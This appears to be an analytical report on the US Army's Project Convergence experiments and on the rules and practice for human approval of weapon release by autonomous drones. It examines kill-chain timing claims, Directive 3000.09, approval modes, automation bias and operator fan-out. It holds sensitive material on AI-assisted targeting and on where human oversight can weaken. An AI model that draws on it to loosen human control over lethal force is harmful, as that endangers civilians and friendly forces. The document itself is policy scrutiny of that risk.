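Official accounts of the early exercises disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) reports that the 2020 exercise ended on September 1 and that about 500 people attended. An Army news article, Lacdan's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (2020), reports that it ended on September 18, with more than 800 people and two further days of demonstrations the following week. For 2021, the Congressional Research Service counts about 7,000 people and 107 technologies.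 Richardson, then deputy commander of Army Futures Command, which ran the series, gives nearly 1,500 participants and more than 180 technologies in *Project Convergence* (2022). The figure of 7,000 may include support staff at other bases.

### From a satellite to a cannon

The targets in 2020 were mockups of tanks, air-defense weapons and other equipment, spread across the desert. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement from start to finish:

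1. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, roughly 1,700 kilometers from Yuma.
2. A program called Prometheus combined the images with other sensor data and picked out likely targets.
3. The targets appeared on a shared digital map, the Tactical Assault Kit, which also showed friendly forces.
4. A program called FIRESTORM recommended a weapon, in this case a prototype long-range cannon.
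5. Operators approved the recommendation.
6. The cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

FIRESTORM stands for "FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations". It compares the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the other threats nearby. It also checks that two weapons aren't about to fire at the same target, which staff would otherwise settle by phone. Software is well suited to this work because the number of options grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. Five weapons can be paired with five targets in 120 ways, and ten weapons with ten targets in about 3.6 million.

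FIRESTORM improved a lot at Yuma. The US government owns the program, so programmers could change it on the spot without asking a company's permission, according to The Washington Times (2020). *Project Convergence* (2021), by Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, and Hagner, one of his staff, reports that FIRESTORM rose from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical maturity, roughly from a laboratory proof of concept to a working prototype in realistic surroundings.

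FIRESTORM's recommendations depended on the accuracy of the targets it received. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to check what it had found. The Army did not publish an error rate. If the software correctly identified 95 percent of contacts, an operator who received 100 recommendations in an hour would have to catch five mistakes, and faster processing would leave less time to catch each one.

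### Where the clock starts and stops

The Army's claim has several versions. Gen. Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, gave one before the demonstrations, in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, and another in his 2021 article. A U.S. Army article gives a third. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* is a reporter's account of the September 21 demonstration. Lt. Gen. James Richardson gave a later version at an event hosted by the think tank CSIS, which published the transcript as *Project Convergence*.

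| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (officials at Yuma) | A sensor collects data | The weapon receives an order | 20 minutes |
| Under 20 seconds (Murray, 2020) | A satellite or drone detects the target | Artillery fires | "Tens of minutes" |
| 32 seconds (Army article) | Not defined | Soldiers receive the data | Almost 20 minutes |
| Under a minute (September 21) | A satellite spots an object | The cannon fires | Tens of minutes |
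| Under 30 seconds (Murray, 2021) | Someone or something identifies the target | The engagement begins | 10 to 20 minutes |
| "Seconds" (Richardson, after the 2021 exercise) | A soldier sees the target | Rounds reach the target | 14 minutes on average |

The chain became between 10 and 60 times faster, depending on which figures one uses. Even a tenfold speedup would be a large gain. A vehicle driving at 36 kilometers per hour covers 12 kilometers in 20 minutes but only 200 meters in 20 seconds.

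Most versions stop timing before the shell lands. At an average of 450 meters per second, a shell needs about 90 seconds to travel 40 kilometers. Counting from detection to impact would change the improvement from 60 times (20 minutes to 20 seconds) to about 12 times (21.5 minutes to 110 seconds). Richardson spoke of seconds until rounds were on the target, so his version can't apply to a 40-kilometer shot.

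The reported times also leave out the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. A satellite 500 kilometers up takes about 95 minutes to circle the Earth and can see a given place for around ten minutes at most on each pass. Gary Lambert, who led the Army's data analysis in 2021, said at the CSIS event that his team had concentrated on the steps from the satellite down to the weapon and had rather forgotten how long a satellite might take to come around again. A commander who has to wait an hour for a picture gains little from saving 19 minutes afterward.

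In at least one case, the reported time included a person's decision. Stars and Stripes reported that on September 21 a commander approved the strike and soldiers fired the cannon, all in under a minute. The published figures don't show how many of those seconds the commander used. In the 20-second version, the software and radio links took up part of the time, so the operator probably had a few seconds to look at a recommendation and click. There would have been no time to send a drone for a second look unless it was already overhead, because a drone flying at 70 meters per second needs almost two and a half minutes to cover 10 kilometers.

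The comparison is uneven. Richardson's 14 minutes is an average from the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where soldiers see an opposing force coming down a valley and call for artillery. They are tired, the enemy is trying to surprise them, and they don't know when the next target will appear. At Yuma, ten operators in a small warehouse ran a planned sequence on a network that engineers had built for the event. Some of the time saved surely came from the software, but some came from having everyone ready. The Army could have separated these effects by having the same ten people handle the same targets by radio and telephone, but it has not published such a test.

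The 20-second figure also looks like a best case. Developers told Fox News that the process took as little as 20 seconds "in some cases". *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that Murray had set 20 seconds as the goal in advance. Roque, who watched the demonstrations for Janes, found them hard to follow at times and wrote in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its goal. The Congressional Research Service was more guarded, writing that the sequence "was supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds".

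### Two missed targets

C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* describes how the Army missed two targets on September 23, 2020, while its secretary and chief of staff watched. In one case, a shell from a prototype cannon landed right beside its target but failed to explode. In the other, a Gray Eagle, a large Army drone, found a target and sent a second drone the command to drop a glide bomb. The Gray Eagle was supposed to guide the bomb over the Army's network but lost the connection.

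Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, said the Army had come to Yuma to speed up the flow of information between sensor and weapon, not to test precision weapons. That is a fair answer about the shell, whose faulty fuze had nothing to do with software, but it doesn't excuse the bomb's failure, which involved the network the Army had come to test.

Murray said that ground vehicles could reach one another over the network, and so could aircraft, but that connecting the two groups was hard. Coffman told Lacdan that the network would not be "sufficient to scale". Programmers rewrote code every night to keep it all working. That is sensible in an experiment, but it means that the system changed during the exercise and that its engineers were nearby when it failed.

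Ryan McCarthy, then the Army secretary, said the AI would need hundreds or thousands of repetitions and that visitors to the demonstrations might have seen the fourth. "Come back when there's 400," he said. At 95 percent confidence, four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 percent, while 400 in a row would lower that upper limit to less than 1 percent.

### More measurement in 2021

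The 2021 exercise had a much better plan for collecting evidence. A board of 19 senior officers from five services spent about six months agreeing on five questions, such as how much network capacity the services needed to fight together. Analysts broke each question into things they could measure, then decided who would measure them, where and how. Richardson said more than 300 analysts and data collectors worked at two main sites. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of data collectors at 900.

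The participants followed seven scenarios, including missile defense, resupply by partly autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance with AI, and an attack by vehicles that used AI to recognize targets. Each scenario ran for about a week, and on Fridays the organizers cut off satellite navigation or some of the radio links to see what would still work. Richardson admitted that on some Mondays they had caused similar outages by accident.

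The most specific findings were about problems. On some days, messages in which vehicles and soldiers reported their own positions took up 96 percent of the network's capacity. On a link that carries 10 megabits per second, that would leave 0.4 megabits per second for everything else, so a 5-megabyte picture of a target would take 100 seconds to send instead of four. That is too slow for a 20-second engagement, and each robot added to the network sends more position messages.

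The services also had no common message format for reporting destroyed targets. Col. Toby Magsig, who planned and ran the exercise, warned that an algorithm could use up a unit's ammunition on a target that had already been destroyed, and his team proposed a format to prevent this. Richardson wrote that none of the five "data fabrics" being tested was mature enough. Data fabrics are software that lets different databases exchange information. Gateways between the services' networks helped them share data, but a failure in one gateway could cut everyone off.

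These findings are more convincing than the successes the Army reported because they are specific and the Army had no reason to exaggerate them. On speed, the officials at CSIS said only that the time had fallen to "seconds". Lambert would not say how many combinations of sensor and weapon the teams had tried. The Army had presumably recorded thousands of timings, and outsiders would have learned far more from the median and the slowest tenth than from the best result.

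Richardson opened his 2022 article with a broader complaint about military experiments from Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary. "Show me where it matters," Kendall said. He wanted proof that connecting people and moving information changed the result of an operation. Richardson's answer was mostly about integration. He reported that an F-35B had passed targets to ground weapons, that the services had found bad data standards, and that the Army had changed its requirements. He called the 2020 exercise "rudimentary and ground-centric". He did not report that a force with the new network won more battles or lost fewer soldiers.

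### Relays, scouts and helicopters

The Army's air-launched effects, small drones that launch from helicopters, helped with the network problem in 2020 by relaying messages between vehicles and aircraft that could not reach each other directly. The same estimate of radio range used for fighters and their wingmen puts the limit between two vehicles with 2-meter-high antennas at about 12 kilometers, even on flat ground. A drone 300 meters up can reach either vehicle from 77 kilometers away. Murray said the relays made the first connection between ground and air, but crosswinds kept them from flying on many days.

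The Army also practiced handing over control of drones. On August 26, 2020, it passed control of a Gray Eagle between operators over a network at China Lake in California, according to a caption in C4ISRNET. In a separate aviation exercise in spring 2021, operators on the battlefield took over a drone and sent it to gather data on targets, Breaking Defense reported. Defense Daily's *Army Details Project Convergence Data Informing Progress* shows a prototype launcher on a Black Hawk helicopter that was part of that autumn's Project Convergence.

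These flights are some evidence that one operator can hand control of a drone to another and that a helicopter can carry its own scout drones, but much weaker evidence of how well a helicopter crew can direct them. A Black Hawk has two pilots, so one could manage drones while the other flew, which an F-22's single pilot can't do. The Army's published figures on these flights do not include the number of drones per crew, the time an order took, or how often an order went wrong.

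### Robots at the front

Ground robots have taken part from the start. In 2020, the Origin and Pegasus robots worked with small drones to map terrain and look for targets hidden in thick vegetation. They used thermal and ordinary cameras and sent their findings to the soldiers' shared map. Lacdan describes a gradual plan in which the vehicles would follow waypoints in 2020 and search an area together in 2021. A person chooses the route when vehicles follow waypoints, but vehicles searching as a team have to divide the ground among themselves and detect when one has broken down.

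By 2024 the Army was placing robots in infantry units, in what it calls human-machine integrated formations. It wants a machine to be the first to meet the enemy. At Fort Irwin, infantry from an experimental company worked with four-legged robots, which the U.S. Army's *Transforming DOD* calls the soldiers' "eyes and ears". At Camp Pendleton, a cargo drone landed supplies on a beach. Officials described a "monumental" improvement that year in connecting sensors with weapons and sharing data with allies, according to Defense Daily's *Officials Detail ‘Monumental’ Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies*.

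The 2025 exercise gave robots a harder job in a combined arms breach, an attack through mines, wire or ditches that an enemy is guarding. Breaching is among the most dangerous things soldiers do. Some of the force fires at the defenders and hides the obstacle with smoke while engineers clear a lane for the rest to drive through. The engineers are stuck in one predictable place under fire, so there is a strong case for sending machines instead.

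Overland AI fitted its self-driving software to a small cargo vehicle for a breaching exercise with an Army engineer brigade. Defence Industry Europe's *Overland AI showcases autonomous ground breaching capability at Project Convergence Capstone 5* calls the demonstration a success. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *Army chief mulls Project Convergence’s future, with industry mixed on event’s value* (2025) shows the same type of vehicle carrying quadcopters. Engineers also tried a drone called GOBLIN (Ground Obstacle Breaching Lane Neutralizer).

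A breach is a demanding test because each step depends on the one before. If four robots each have a 90 percent chance of finishing their part, all four succeed only 66 percent of the time. Public accounts of the 2024 and 2025 exercises contain little about how often a robot lost its link, drained its battery or took a wrong turn, so nobody outside the Army can do this calculation with real figures.

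Part of the 2025 scenario was also fictional. Robotic vehicles led the charge onto an enemy base once its defenses were down, but the Army did not yet have such vehicles (Defense One, 2025). Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, called the experiment "really, really worthwhile", but he was considering whether the series should continue, and some participating companies doubted its value.

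Another gap is the number of people needed to operate each machine. One of the Army's photographs from 2026 shows two soldiers operating a single armed drone, but one of them may have been a trainee or a lookout, and one photograph can't establish the usual crew size. A formation that needs two people per drone has fewer soldiers for other work. ARX Robotics sent eight ground vehicles to the 2026 exercise, according to Defence Leaders' *ARX Robotics UGVs Prove Combat-Ready in Largest Project Convergence Exercise Yet*. The company says in Army Technology that they completed every scenario by "remote operation". If that means steering by hand, each vehicle could need its own driver.

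### A division in the desert

The 2026 exercise mainly tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of radios, computers and software meant to give every commander in a division the same data. The 4th Infantry Division used it for ten days against the regiment that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin. Drones and autonomous vehicles took part, but the evaluation focused on how quickly data moved and whether it helped commanders, as a staff officer explained in *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026).

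An enemy who fights back provides a much better test than mockups. Col. Shaun Conlin, one of the organizers, said earlier experiments had been "strictly controlled" and that this one allowed much more free play (Borgeson, 2026, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*). Free play can reveal failures that a scripted exercise would not, but it also makes successes harder to explain.

The simulation of enemy electronic attacks was less complete. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that computers filled the network with realistic messages from imaginary units, and that more than 100 assessors recorded what happened. But the simulation team was still working on better models of a jammed or failing network and hoped to have them ready for the next experiment. This gap matters because jamming is the most likely way for an enemy to break the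 link between people and their machines.

DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is the best outside account, from a reporter who spent four days there and spoke with dozens of soldiers. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "ready, but not done". Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI tools. They also said that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications left out data they needed. They found they could keep an antenna working by cooling it with a T-shirt soaked in iced water.

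The Army declared NGC2 ready for more units on July 29, the last day of the exercise, when it was very unlikely that analysts had worked through ten days of data. In June it had already chosen Anduril to lead work on the shared data software, under a contract worth up to $20 billion. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) states that NGC2 has shortened the "digital kill chain" and lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it gives no figures, although the Army did give one in 2020.

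### What outside reviewers examined

Outside reviewers have mostly looked at management and cost. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) credits the Army with collecting soldiers' feedback and changing its equipment in response. It also found that the Army had no detailed schedule for reaching its goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. The Army estimates that equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost over $1 billion. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations. GAO did not assess whether soldiers and robots fight better together.

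GAO's report shows that detailed test data exist. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the offices that buy the equipment, wrote evaluation reports after several NGC2 trials. One covered a trial in January and February 2026 and concluded that the communications equipment was "resilient and effective", although the trial had not stressed it to full capacity. Equipment that works under a moderate load may fail under a heavy one, as the 2021 network did, so "resilient" was a strong conclusion to draw from this trial.

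After the first exercise, Thomas Spoehr, a retired general at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that the Army needs faster targeting. But he warned in *Project Convergence* (2020) that the exercise's success could mislead the Army. Murray and Hagner called similar warnings about adding too many systems too quickly "valid". The next exercise had more than three times as many technologies, so it was even harder to tell which of them made a difference.

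Some of this is unavoidable, because defense experiments always trade rigor against speed, according to a study by IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon. The Army has chosen speed, which suits its aim of finding faults early while they are cheap to fix. The results are good evidence about faults but don't support precise claims about performance.

The 14-minute average came from soldiers facing a live opposing force at Fort Irwin. In 2026 the Army spent ten days there with a full division, a similar opponent and more than 100 assessors. The assessors could have timed the same interval, from when a soldier saw the enemy to when rounds landed, which would have given a better comparison. If they did, the Army has not published the result.

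## Who decides to fire, and at what point in the engagement?

A person gave the order to shoot in every live firing for which an armed force or manufacturer has described that order. In the table below, "simulated" means testers supplied the target's data themselves, and "unpublished" means the public accounts of the firing omit that detail.

| Firing | Find | Fix | Track | Target | Engage | Assess | Where the authorizing person sat | Military or contractor |
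|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A missile, July 2026 | Simulated | Simulated | Machine | Person | Machine | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| YFQ-42A missile, November 2026 | Simulated | Simulated | Unpublished | Unpublished | Machine | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| MQ-28 missile, December 2025 | Both | Both | Both | Person | Machine | Unpublished | E-7A radar aircraft | Unpublished |
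| MQ-28 bomb, announced December 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Person | Machine | Unpublished | Ground station | Contractor (Boeing) |
| Project Convergence cannon, 2020 | Machine | Both | Unpublished | Both | Person | Unpublished | Unpublished | Military |

For the MQ-28's missile shot, the crew and sensors of a Super Hornet found the target. For the Army's cannon strike, software recommended the weapon, a commander approved the strike and soldiers fired.

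It matters who employs the person authorizing a shot, because in a war the authority to fire comes down a military chain of command. Newdick and Rogoway say a Boeing operator authorized the MQ-28's bomb, presumably following a test plan rather than rules of engagement. For the July missile, the U.S. Air Force credited a test team of active-duty military, government civilians and contractors, and the operator could have come from any of these groups. The November launch is the least documented of the five.

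### Two statements in one press release

The Air Force promised in its announcement of the July launch that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person makes the decision and the aircraft carries it out. How much the person decides depends on the parameters, which the Air Force has not defined and which could describe at least three arrangements.

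Under **shot-by-shot approval**, the pilot agrees to one missile at one contact, at about the moment of firing. The aircraft then checks the range and angle, passes the target's data to the missile and releases it, roughly as a fighter's weapons computer does. The parameters would be limits such as an expiry time for the approval. The pilot still makes nearly all the judgments, including whether anything has changed since the contact appeared.

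Under target approval, the pilot marks a contact, and the aircraft chooses when to fire, from where and perhaps how many times. Minutes may pass between the approval and the shot. A target jet flying at 250 meters per second covers 30 kilometers in two minutes, enough time to turn for home or enter a civil air route. The pilot has already judged what the target is, but must keep watching it over a working link to judge whether shooting it is still right.

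Under **area approval**, the pilot describes the targets instead of picking them, for example as any aircraft in a marked box that flies fast and doesn't identify itself as friendly. Software selects the contacts that match, and nobody has to check a match before the missile is launched. The pilot judges whether the rule is sound without having seen the aircraft it will apply to. If the software wrongly matches 1 harmless aircraft in 100, and 40 harmless aircraft cross the box during a patrol, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent.

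If four enemy aircraft arrive and the wingmen fire two missiles at each, the pilot makes eight decisions under shot-by-shot approval. Target approval takes four decisions, or one if the pilot marks the four aircraft as a group. Area approval takes one, which the pilot could make before any of the aircraft appear.

Area approval is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise, because a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Officers' descriptions of the program fit shot-by-shot approval best. According to Aerospace America, Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told a 2026 conference that software can help identify threats and recommend engagements, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize weapon release. Testers at Eglin also require their software agents to request permission before simulated shots.

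The July launch can't show which of the three arrangements was used, because with one target and one missile they all look much the same from outside. Testers could tell them apart by presenting two contacts that both meet the conditions and having the operator approve only one. If the first missile then missed, they could also see whether the aircraft needed new approval before firing another.

The U.S. Air Force's wording has become firmer over time. In its earlier release about inert missiles, the service wrote that "throughout development and testing" a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions". Commanders can retain authority over a decision and still delegate it, and the statement covers only the period before the aircraft enters service. In July the service called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the program and said the decision itself stays with the operator.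 It also said the operator maintains command and control "at all times", although no radio link can guarantee this.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Air Force has promised more than Pentagon policy requires. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has no general rule that a person must approve each shot.

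The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that human judgment need not mean manual control, since people can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew defending against 20 missiles has less time than a pilot choosing a target, but the flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail.

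Several of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Operators need training in what the system can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it. Testers must try the weapon against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

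Some weapons also need a senior review, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The undersecretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but a law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

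Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A CCA limited to shot-by-shot or target approval would therefore be exempt, but one that also had an area-approval mode would generally need the review, even if crews were told to leave that mode off.

The exemptions for defensive weapons could matter to a loyal wingman too. An operator-supervised weapon doesn't need the senior review if it defends a platform with people aboard against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, or if it defends deployed uncrewed vehicles. In both cases it may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. On a plain reading, a supervised wingman could automatically shoot down missiles aimed at its pilot's F-22 or at itself without that review. It is less clear whether a piloted enemy fighter counts as equipment. The Air Force's promise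 for CCA has no exception for self-defense, so here too it is stricter than the directive.

Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. Its senior review exists for weapons that can fire without anyone in the loop, but Borger told the conference that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

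The officials may be describing military practice rather than policy. Just Security concludes, from a natural reading of the directive, that the US military doesn't currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It adds that no reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon hasn't addressed it directly. The Pentagon can change a practice without rewriting a rule. If the Air Force gave up its promise about CCA, it would probably have to put the aircraft through the senior review, but the directive would not forbid the change.

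### The revision ordered in June 2026

By early December, no new version of the directive was publicly known, three months after the deadline set in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered yearly reviews. The Pentagon could have finished a new version without publishing it, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires it to tell the defense committees of any change within 30 days.

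The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the military's use of AI, partly by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A pilot on the loop can do that, so the definition doesn't require anyone to approve a shot beforehand. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment".

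Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He thought it made sense to update the directive as technology changes. He also told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role into law.

Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and in a letter to the defense secretary he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). This concern applies to loyal wingmen because they would launch missiles in airspace full of crewed aircraft from their own side. Gallego also argued that an enemy could deliberately cause such an accident by deceiving a system fielded too soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous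 weapons policy* (2026). The aim would be to anger an ally into closing its bases or airspace to US forces.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require ways for operators to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, along with records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Such records could let investigators reconstruct what information the software had given a pilot before a mistaken shot. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses.

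As the Arms Control Association describes it, even this bill would not require a person to approve each shot, because it would allow a person to be "on the loop", supervising an attack and able to stop it. The bill would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose funding the department's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

### Australia's layers of control

In a 2019 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from legal review and design through testing and training to the limits commanders set before a mission. Australia is also a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to review the legality of any new weapon.

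Under this approach, a person's approval of a shot is one safeguard among several. People can catch many mistakes before the aircraft takes off, when they have time to think. But the people responsible for each safeguard may come to rely on the others. A designer might accept a vague display because an operator will check the target, while the operator trusts the display because it has passed its tests.

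Boeing's account of the December 2025 shot describes one authorization on a test range and does not commit the air force to a particular way of using the aircraft in service.

### Approving a shot at someone else's track

The person who authorizes a shot may not see the target directly. In the Australian missile trial, the target data came from the Super Hornet, and in the 2020 Army exercise it could come from a satellite.

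A military data link usually sends a target as a track, which includes a number, position, speed, heading, a label such as "unknown" or "hostile" and some measure of accuracy. The label summarizes evidence that may be strong or weak, which could be an infrared picture, the aircraft's radar signature or its failure to answer a coded radio query. A friendly jet with a damaged radio would also fail to answer. If the display shows only the label, the operator can't tell which kind of evidence is behind it.

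The operator can ask the other crew or compare the track with data from another sensor. The E-7A's own powerful radar could have provided that data if it had detected the target independently, but Boeing did not specify whether it had.

Suppose one contact in ten is hostile, and a sensor labels 95 percent of hostile aircraft and 95 percent of harmless ones correctly. When the sensor labels a contact hostile, the chance that it really is hostile is

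(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If a second, independent sensor agrees, the chance rises to about 98 percent. But if the second display only repeats the first sensor's track, the chance stays at 68 percent, even though the operator sees what looks like confirmation. This can easily happen when many aircraft pass tracks to one another, so the software has to record where each track came from.

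The directive calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, which would help if programs applied this requirement to tracks from other aircraft. But its categories apply to the weapon system, so if software elsewhere in the network picked one contact out of hundreds and sent it to the pilot, the wingman would arguably still be semi-autonomous because the pilot made the final choice.

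CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would put the software under the same rules as the missile, which makes sense if the software does most of the choosing. But it is difficult to decide which software should count, since a broad definition might also cover ordinary radar software.

### Is the approval real control or a formality?

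Fighter pilots have long relied on someone else's sensor to fire at targets they couldn't see, often after a controller in a radar aircraft declared the targets hostile, and those launches are generally considered controlled. A person may also have information the software lacks, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago or that a friendly aircraft in the area has lost its radio.

Human approval also protects against software errors shared by many aircraft. If every wingman mistakes the same type of airliner for a bomber, a pilot who refuses the first shot can warn the others. Approval also means that a person can be held legally responsible. The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

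The opposing argument is that a person with the power to refuse may lack both the time and the information to use it. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The soldiers were in the loop, but they accepted the classification and launched.

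The information can also be wrong before it reaches the person. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran because it was labeled as a military facility, reportedly due to outdated data. If a person is always in the loop, as the department maintains, someone approved that strike. NOTUS does not establish that AI chose the school, but the case shows that approval doesn't correct bad data if the approver sees the same data. AI reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Many people could share that work, but someone still needed time to question whether each target was correct.

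An operator who approves what the display recommends may take the blame for an error they had no practical way to detect. The department's statement makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't show that this person had enough information to deserve the blame.

An experiment could measure how well human approval catches software errors. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. An operator who catches 80 percent of the errors lets one through, while one who catches 10 percent lets through four or five. Officials could truthfully describe either operator as a human in the loop, so the useful measures are the share of bad recommendations that operators refuse and the share of good ones they refuse by mistake.

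The public accounts of the five firings don't mention any target that the operator should have refused to engage. As far as outsiders can tell, approving the shot was correct every time. The firings therefore tested whether an order to shoot works, but they provide almost no evidence about how well operators judge whether to give one.

Better software could make this problem worse. After 200 correct recommendations, a pilot may see little point in carefully checking the next one, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Trevithick reported that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey wants the decision to be "largely intuitive" for the person in combat. A simple display would save the pilot time, but it could also hide a track's age or source, which might be the only reason to hesitate.

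Human approval probably ranges from real control to a formality, depending on the shot. A person has real control with several minutes, an independent sensor and a crew to question, but with only three seconds and a red symbol, the same person can do little more than trust the software.

### When the link fails

The Air Force and Boeing announced the first missile launches of the YFQ-44A and MQ-28 without explaining what either drone would do if it lost its link before firing. Under shot-by-shot approval, a wingman without a link could not start a new attack. Under target approval, it could still attack the contact the pilot had marked, much as a fire-and-forget missile does. Under area approval, it could go on choosing targets. Publishing the rule for lost links would therefore answer much of the question raised by the July release.

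Ukraine used a form of target approval in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones carried software that could finish an attack after the signal failed. Letting software finish an attack is easier to justify at an airfield, where most targets stay parked, than against fighters in the air. An aircraft that was clearly hostile when the signal failed might be retreating or mixed in with friendly aircraft a few minutes later.

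Under the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and engage targets that an operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version omits that explicit rule but keeps the general requirement to break off or ask for input when an engagement can't stay within its intended limits. Its definitions still give some protection, since a wingman designed to pick new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous.

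Jamming is also the most likely reason to move the human decision earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could work where radio links don't. Senior Pentagon officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed such a weapon, an attack drone called the V2U, in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without contact with an operator.

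The Air Force currently presents human release decisions as a permanent feature of CCA, and in its July announcement it gave no date or condition for relaxing them. If the service reconsidered, the aircraft themselves might need little change, because a mission software update could replace shot-by-shot approval with area approval. Under the 2023 directive, such an update would generally need the senior review, but the Pentagon has not said publicly whether its revised directive will keep that requirement.

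## How many uncrewed aircraft can one person command well?

If a person has to approve every shot, that person's time limits how many armed drones can fight at once. Planners have proposed giving each fighter two to eight drones, but in the American flights with published details, fighter crews directed only one or two. Fan-out, the number one person can direct without performance falling, depends on the drones, the displays and the person's other tasks.

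### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people supervise robots estimate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to check on the robot and give it new instructions. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one pilot can attend to 120/30 + 1, or five, drones. While the first drone (the "+ 1") flies unattended, the pilot can spend 30 seconds on each of four others and get back to the first just as it needs help.

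The CCA program is trying to lengthen the time a drone can go without the pilot's attention and shorten the time each check takes. Aerospace America reported that Borger, the Air Combat Command officer, described the drones as responding to commands that state the pilot's intent. A drone that works out the details itself needs checking less often, and a clearer display makes each check faster.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the pilot has no other work. In the example, five drones take up all of the pilot's time, so a pilot who needs half of it to fly the fighter and watch for threats could manage only two. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to remember what the next drone was doing. If that adds 10 seconds per drone, fan-out drops from five to four.

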